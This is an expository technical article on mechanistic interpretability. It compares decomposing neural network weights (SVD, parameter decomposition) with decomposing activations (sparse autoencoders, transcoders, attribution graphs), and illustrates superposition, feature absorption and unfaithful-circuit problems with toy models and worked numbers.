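# Interpreting neural networks through their weights, compared with interpreting their activations

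## Weights, activations and the search for a network's parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as examining a model's internal computations, including its activations and the parameters that produce them, in relation to its behaviour. People design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns, and the result is a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers therefore try to divide the network into parts small enough for a person to understand one at a time. Most have split up the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A smaller and newer group splits up the weights, the numbers set during training.

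### What a layer does

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a vector x, by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, the biases. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers. One common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer's output is ReLU(Wx + b). Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix can.

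Training adjusts W and b in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Once training ends, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. For a layer with 1,000 outputs, each input gives one point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. Joining all of a network's weights into one vector represents the whole network as a single point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for the network's parts there because that is the space in which training shapes the network.

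The simplest building block for a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, written uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying an input by uvᵀ takes the dot product of the input with v and scales u by the result, so the output depends on only one direction of the input and always lies along u. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it, so uvᵀ has rank one. A matrix of rank 300 can be decomposed into a sum of 300 or more rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and much of the work on weights is about choosing a good decomposition.

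Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position. Attention modules and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) take turns adding to it. An attention module moves information between positions through several heads. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how much one position draws on another, while a value matrix and an output matrix determine what information the head moves. An MLP works on each position separately. One matrix maps the residual stream into a wider layer of neurons, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far.

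The model's final output is a probability for every possible next token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.25 contributes log 4, about 1.39. To compare two sets of predictions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens of P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the two probabilities for a token. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Researchers often use it to measure the effect of an ablation, which removes a part of the model, wholly by setting it to zero or partly by scaling it down, to see whether the output changes. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that part active.

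### Five features in two dimensions

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This makes it hard to treat single neurons as the network's parts, although they are the obvious candidates. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

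Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a network small enough to draw. Its input is a list of five numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero when its feature is absent and between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network compresses the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and is trained to rebuild all five from those two using the transpose of the same matrix, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W has two rows and five columns, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the two-dimensional space.

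When the features are often present, the trained network keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network keeps all five, and the columns point to the corners of a pentagon. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the pentagon is regular. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that in the limiting case, where exactly one feature is present at a time, the regular pentagon is a critical point of the loss, meaning that the slope there is zero in every direction.

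In this example, the five columns are unit vectors 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is therefore cos 72° = 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.81. The table shows Wᵀh, the five readings before the bias and the ReLU are applied, for three inputs in which every active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
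|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other four readings are interference and should be zero. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the two neighbours to zero as well, but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Trained networks compromise with a slightly negative bias and columns whose length compensates for it, which is why the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues found do not lie exactly on the unit circle.

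The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. Their columns add up to a vector that points exactly along column 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 alone were present at strength 0.62. The rest of the network receives only h, so its output is the same in both cases.

This is why the inputs have to be sparse, that is, mostly zero. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs. If each is present half the time, they coincide on 81%. A network that sees few collisions gains more by storing the three extra features than it loses when features collide. The loss has the same trade-off in it. For inputs with one feature at full strength, and features of equal importance, Elhage and colleagues write it as

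Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU and bias, the second sum becomes Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², so an overlap of −0.81 adds a lot to the loss. A purely linear network therefore never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present at a time.

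*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats the same network at any size. If there are no more represented features than hidden dimensions, their vectors can all be at right angles. With more features than that, some vectors have to overlap. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network could hold a great many features with far less interference than in the pentagon.

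Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but these neurons are weak evidence for it, because work that the survey cites found that they can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

### What is represented and how it is computed

Someone who recorded h for many sparse inputs to the pentagon network would see most of the points fall on five rays, and could work out which feature each ray stands for. This would show what the network represents, but the weights determine how the points get there and what happens to them next. The columns of W set the directions of the rays, and Wᵀ, the bias and the ReLU turn the points into outputs. The two descriptions nearly coincide in this network because it only stores and recovers features. They can differ in larger networks, and researchers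 who take the two approaches disagree about whether describing the activations is enough or whether they also have to decompose the weights.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) write that activations represent information, while weights read it, transform it and write new information, so finding a feature in the activations does not reveal which weights create or use it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually name such a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. This shows the contexts in which the feature appears, but not how suppressing it would change the computation.

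A more pessimistic argument appears in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It separates "features of the activations" from "features of the model", and its examples show how the two can differ:

- A network computes some function of two inputs, x and y. In the data, every pair (x, y) happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. An analysis of the activations may well find the curve, which plays no role in the computation.
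- Some activations represent a blue square, a red square, a blue circle or a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. A method that prefers few active features will still return the four combinations, because then only one is active at a time instead of two.
- Ten neurons together approximate x². The next matrix reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space and ignores the other nine. Nothing in the activations marks that direction out. Only the outgoing weights do.

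Several readers of the post objected that a researcher could detect the unused curve by changing the feature and checking whether the output responds. They also argued that a person who wants to know which concepts are present may not care whether the network handles "red square" as one feature or two. The Apollo researchers answered that anyone who has to consult the later computation to find the right features is no longer relying on activations alone. The objection about the curve seems right, but it is weaker for the ten neurons, because an intervention can only test a direction that someone has already proposed. All of these examples were constructed, so they do not show how often real networks behave this way. The Apollo researchers also acknowledged that they had no conclusive argument.

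Weights are also hard to interpret. There are far more weights than activations at any one layer. A matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and, as Cao and colleagues point out, the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to anything the network does on real inputs. One reader of the Apollo post remarked that someone who knew all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B could not tell whether it was safe without also knowing what A and B are. Methods that split weights therefore still run the network on data.

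### Why researchers want parts, and how they check them

Parts are most immediately useful for explanation, because a person can study a small part in relative isolation but cannot study millions of weights at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) name two more practical aims, which are to predict how a network will behave on inputs unlike those on which researchers studied it, and to edit the weights so that one behaviour changes predictably. They argue that describing a network with some other kind of function, fitted to its activations, makes both aims harder, because the description is difficult to trace back to the weights and nonlinearities that perform the network's computation. However, Barez and colleagues warn that locating a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

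Searching for a network's parts also assumes that it has them. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. A mechanism here is a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might be spread over several neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

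Researchers don't know the correct set of parts for a language model, so they can't check a proposed set against it. They therefore start with toy networks whose mechanisms they know, or have good reason to assume, from how the network was built or trained. They call these mechanisms the ground truth. In the pentagon network, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the ground truth is a set of five rank-one matrices, each of which holds one column of W and zeros everywhere else. W has rank two, so two rank-one matrices would be enough to rebuild it, but then almost every input would need both. With five, an input that contains only feature 1 needs only one of them. The other four columns multiply zeros on the way in, and on the way out they contribute only interference, which the bias and the ReLU are there to remove. A method passes the test if it recovers those five columns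 from the trained weights and the data.

Such a test is slightly less conclusive than the term "ground truth" suggests. In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan pressed Sharkey, one of the researchers behind the parameter-space approach, on whether a true decomposition exists at all. Sharkey had not settled the question. Even for a hand-designed network, Sharkey said, another person could offer an equivalent description with more pieces or more complicated ones, which would still be an explanation, only a worse one. What counts as the right answer therefore depends on a preference for short, simple descriptions. Filan also worried that the early toy tests were more about representation than about mechanisms. Sharkey shared the worry and explained that the team had chosen simple networks in which features and mechanisms correspond because it is harder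 to train a network that computes in several steps and still be fairly sure of the right answer.

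## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The pentagon network's five features are visible in a plot, but a language model's activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows how many features they contain. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to learn a dictionary of candidate feature directions.

An SAE has two parts. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes a list of numbers f, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of a:

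f = σ(E(a − d) + e)

â = Df + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are biases, and σ is the ReLU or a close relative. Each entry of f is a latent. A row of E determines when the latent is active, and the matching column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the main part of the training loss as

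‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises having many active latents. In the standard version, S(f) is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. Some variants control L0, the number of active latents, more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold.

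### From latents to a graph of the computation

An SAE describes the activations at one place, but not how an MLP turns one set of latents into the next, because the MLP's nonlinearity makes the effect of each latent depend on all the others. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP. If nothing else lies between two latents, the effect of the first on the second is the first latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the second latent's encoder vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

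A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖₗfₖ

The matrix Dₖₗ maps the latents of layer k to the output of layer l. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers, plus a sparsity penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖D‖·f) for each latent, where f is the latent's activation and ‖D‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Since tanh levels off at 1, the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

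The team trained such transcoders, with up to 30 million latents, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest transcoder trained on it, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

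To study a single prompt, they correct the remaining errors by hand. They add to each layer the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's, and hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they took on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model exactly, and the only nonlinearities left are the latents' own thresholds. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error corrections and the candidate output tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

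Aₛₜ = fₛ·wₛₜ

where wₛₜ sums over all the linear routes from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A latent's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

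When Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for instance, the graph has three main paths. They start at the words Digital, Analytics and Group, pass through latents that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and meet at latents that promote "DAG". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of Haiku's behaviours, including planning, refusals and hallucination. In the hallucination study, latents for "can't answer" were suppressed when the prompt named someone the model had learned about, such as Michael Jordan, but not when it named the invented Michael Batkin. The arithmetic graphs contained a kind of lookup table, in which latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed latents for answers ending in 5.

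These are detailed findings about a commercial model, and weight-based methods have produced nothing comparable at that scale. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The critics and builders of sparse autoencoders and transcoders also overlap. Researchers from Apollo and Anthropic worked together on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), and Ameisen and colleagues themselves list most of the critics' objections.

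### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad latent often splits into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". They did not think this was necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify. Splitting causes more difficulty in attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. The team works around this by grouping related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting when they decompose weights.

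Absorption does more damage, because it makes a latent's apparent meaning wrong. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both on the word "short", for an L1 penalty of 2. Alternatively, the "short" latent can point along the sum of the two directions, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off for this word. If decoder vectors have unit length, the penalty falls to √2, about 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as accurate. The loss therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short".

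Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four known features in 50 dimensions. The first was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the second appeared only with the first, the first latent was inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder vector became the sum of both features' directions.

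They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A latent specific to that word was active instead. This second latent had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. After the researchers removed the direction from the second latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. Someone using a single latent to detect deception, for example, could miss cases in the same way.

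The best-known response is the Matryoshka SAE of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Its latents form nested groups, from the first few latents up to the full dictionary, and the loss requires each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group has too few latents to use one on a single word such as "short", so its "starts with S" latent has to be active on that word as well. This avoided absorption in a toy model with known features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B have much less absorption and splitting than other designs, although nothing guarantees that two training runs find the same latents.

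### Tests on features that researchers chose

Several groups have tested SAEs on artificial activations, for which the true features are known. They choose the feature directions, add up a random few for each sample, and check whether the SAE finds the directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form hierarchies, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably always have fewer latents than the model has features. The researchers measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it catches. The best design, Matryoshka, reached 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers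 reached 0.97, so the SAEs failed to extract some of the information in the activations. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but was poor at finding the features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a more crowded problem, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. Random directions in 100 dimensions have dot products of about 0.1, so the other active features disturb a direct reading of any one feature by roughly 0.4 of its strength, compared with about 0.2 in the larger benchmark. When all features were equally common, three of four designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. But TopK found 99.9%, so crowding alone does not explain the failures. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, TopK found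 43% and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. Matryoshka was one of those three, although it led the larger benchmark, so a design's ranking depends heavily on what researchers assume about the features.

The same team also trained SAEs on real activations while restricting what they could learn. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing facts. The comparison slightly favors the restricted SAEs, because a vector can change a good deal and still meet the 0.8 limit. With completely fixed decoder vectors, the editing score fell to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs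 fail in general. Other work supports the criticism. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its result in its title, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the measures in the most widely used SAE benchmark should not be used.

SAEs have since improved on the artificial data. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a researcher had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 experiment on the 16,384-feature benchmark, giving it occasional hints. Within about two days, it had raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the classifiers. One change was to repeat the encoding step, each time correcting the latents for what the reconstruction had missed. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84; a perfect encoder with the same number of latents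 would reach about 0.87. The researcher suspects that some of the gain is specific to this benchmark, and early results on language models were mixed.

### Features that lie on curves

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, but some properties vary continuously, and the activations that represent them lie on a curve or surface. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent covered one arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found a similar pattern, with each latent covering part of the curve or surface, and concluded that only the whole group of latents represents the shape.

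*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at Apollo, describes a further problem. An SAE might cover a curve with 500 short segments, while the model's later layers use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where precision matters. The activations don't show which 100 directions the later layers use. Transcoders have the same problem. One reader pointed out that if an MLP only rotates the curve, a transcoder will still cut it into segments, and the Apollo researchers agreed.

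*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a note by an Anthropic researcher, treats tiling mostly as a failure of simplicity. Many small latents can describe a curve accurately, but they are tedious to read. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to know what the activations contain, but it doesn't help someone who wants the 100 directions that the later layers use. The Apollo researchers make this point with neurons, which reproduce the activations perfectly, though hardly anyone considers them a sufficient explanation.

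### Attention

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show that an attention head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked 1945.

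An attention score depends on two positions, so the natural way to explain it is to list pairs of latents, one from each position, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. Several heads may also perform one function together. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for tracing attention through interactions between features. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider it a weakness of activation-based methods that researchers have struggled to use a single one for both MLPs and attention. Their own method decomposes the attention matrices in the same way as the model's other matrices.

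### Same outputs, different mechanism

Bushnaq and colleagues' main objection is that a transcoder is a different function from the MLP it imitates, with its own weights and far more units, and it can reach the right outputs in a way the MLP does not. Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs, which model what the activations represent, to transcoders, which model a computation. Any clear description of the activations is valid, but a transcoder's description of the computation can be false.

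Olah's toy model shows this happening in a network whose mechanism is known exactly. The network takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are sparse, with each entry either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the right latents, one for each ReLU. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, using the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network treats p like any other input and handles its three non-zero entries separately. But the transcoder learned an extra latent, which adds

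p·ReLU(λp·x − b)

to the output. The latents for the first three entries shifted so that they were inactive on p. The sparsity penalty explains why. Three latents have to be active to handle p correctly, and the extra latent does it alone.

Setting λ = 1 and b = 2 makes the numbers easy to follow, but training may produce other values. The table shows the first three entries of each vector.

| Input | Network's output | p·x − 2 | Extra latent's contribution |
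|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | −1.5 | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder and the network agree exactly on p. If the first entry of p drops to 0.9, only the first output of the network changes, but all three outputs of the extra latent change. On ordinary sparse inputs the extra latent is inactive, and the other latents produce the transcoder's output. Measuring reconstruction error on the training data would therefore miss the problem. Anyone who read the transcoder's latents would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised p.

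The difference does appear in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. At p, for these three entries, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the extra latent's has ones everywhere. Olah added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, using random vectors to estimate it with little computation. The memorising latent disappeared, though the latents for the first three entries were still slightly off. A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be a mistake in a real model, because a feature spread over ten neurons would bring in traces of everything else those neurons represent. Olah describes the note as preliminary, though one clear counterexample is enough for its main purpose.

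Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a two-layer network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer contains ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), one of which equals 1 when a and b differ, and two more neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is 1 only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

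The loss encourages a cross-layer transcoder to write to several layers with one latent instead of using a separate latent in each. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, its concatenated decoder vector has length 1, and writing another vector of length 1 to a second layer raises this only to 1.41. A separate latent in the second layer would add 1. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the cross-layer transcoder left out steps, because nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

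One reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it gives wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but wanted a stricter standard, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. The reader's standard seems sufficient for forecasting a model's behaviour, but it is too weak for determining whether the model computed its answer or looked it up.

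Because accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. When they ablated latents in that model, the effects on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence their graphs predicted. When they perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for the next few steps of a computation, but much less so over many layers.

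## Factorising weight matrices without regard to behaviour

Researchers can split a layer's weight matrix by linear algebra instead of training a transcoder to imitate the layer. The standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which takes only the weight matrix as input and returns rank-one matrices that sum exactly to it. But SVD uses no information about what the network does with the weights, so these matrices may or may not correspond to parts of the network's computation.

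### Singular value decomposition

SVD writes a matrix of rank r as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁ to vᵣ are input directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and u₁ to uᵣ are output directions with the same properties. Each piece takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The singular values are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the rank-k matrix closest to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries. W can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, but requiring the right angles leaves only one if no two singular values are equal.

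In a transformer, these directions can often be matched to words. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to give every token a score. If a piece writes to the residual stream, multiplying its output direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the piece promotes. Researchers tried this on GPT-2 models in 2022 and found that the top tokens often shared a theme. In one late attention head, for instance, one direction promoted words about fire and another promoted words about ice.

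This way of reading a direction assumes that later layers pass it on more or less unchanged. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this assumption on Gemma-2-2B by adding directions to the residual stream and comparing the resulting change in token scores with the change that the unembedding matrix predicts. For directions from the MLPs, the rank correlation was about 0.91 in the last layer and between 0.35 and 0.69 in the seven layers before it. In the first six layers it was close to zero, so the vocabulary is almost no guide to what the early MLPs write.

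### Products of attention matrices

An attention head has four matrices, and factorising each one separately gives arbitrary results. Leaving aside biases and a scaling factor, the score that determines how much position r draws on position s is

(W_Q r)·(W_K s) = rᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)s

where r and s stand for the two residual-stream vectors. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix, and W_K by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, changes both matrices and their SVDs but leaves every score the same. Only the product W_QᵀW_K matters. In the same way, the head's output is a weighted average of the vectors W_O W_V s, so only the product of the output and value matrices affects what the head moves.

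Both products map the residual stream to itself, which makes them easier to interpret than the four original matrices. A piece of the query-key product adds σ(u·r)(v·s) to the score, so it contributes a lot when one position's vector, r, lies along u and the other's, s, lies along v. A piece of the output-value product takes the component of the earlier position's vector along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction at the current position. In GPT-2 Small, a head has 64 internal dimensions, so each product has at most 64 pieces.

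In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) factorised these products and the MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then looked for the pieces that the model needs for a particular task. They gave each piece a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original. One task used prompts such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", which should continue with "Jerry". About 9% of the pieces reproduced the model's prediction on 77% of these prompts. On a task about predicting larger numbers, 5% of the pieces reproduced only a third of the predictions. The trained masks preserved behaviour much better than keeping the pieces with the largest singular values.

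Ahmad and colleagues found pieces that seem to do different jobs within one head that matters for the name task. The first piece responds to the first token of the prompt. The seventh separates names from actions, with values of +2.78 for "Mary" and −4.33 for "went". The 28th responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. These roles are plausible, but the masks could only scale the directions that SVD produced, so the experiment can't rule out that a different set of directions would explain the head with fewer pieces.

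Some of the clearest evidence that singular directions can be useful comes from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) factorised the output-value products in CLIP's image encoder and described each output direction as a combination of a few text concepts. One direction matched "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases. They then used a language model to judge from the descriptions which directions were about backgrounds, and set the singular values of those directions to zero. On a test that shows birds against misleading backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. An earlier method, which labels whole heads from their activations and removes them, reached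 68.0%, so the extra precision of editing single directions helped only a little.

### Five features and two singular directions

The pentagon network shows what happens when a matrix has to handle more features than its rank. The five columns of its encoder W are unit vectors, so their squared lengths sum to 5. Because they are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, this total splits equally between the two dimensions:

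WWᵀ = 2.5 × I

where I is the identity matrix. The singular values are the square roots of 2.5 and 2.5, so both are about 1.58. With a tie, the output directions are arbitrary, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane give a valid SVD. The table shows two of the possible choices. Each entry is the amount that a piece writes along its output direction when one feature is present at strength 1.

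| Active feature | Piece 1, along column 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 1, rotated by 45° | Piece 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.99 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.45 | −0.89 |

Under the first choice, the two pieces are the two rows of W, and feature 1 uses one piece while every other feature uses both. Under the second choice, every feature uses both pieces. No two columns are at right angles, so no choice can line up with more than one feature.

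A trained network would rarely have exactly equal singular values, but small differences between them do not make SVD recover the features. If column 1 is 5% longer than the others, the singular values become 1.61 and 1.58, and the first output direction points along column 1. If column 2 is longer instead, that direction turns by 72 degrees. In both cases the second direction matches no feature. By a measure that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature in the pentagon has 0.4 of a dimension, but SVD can assign only whole dimensions.

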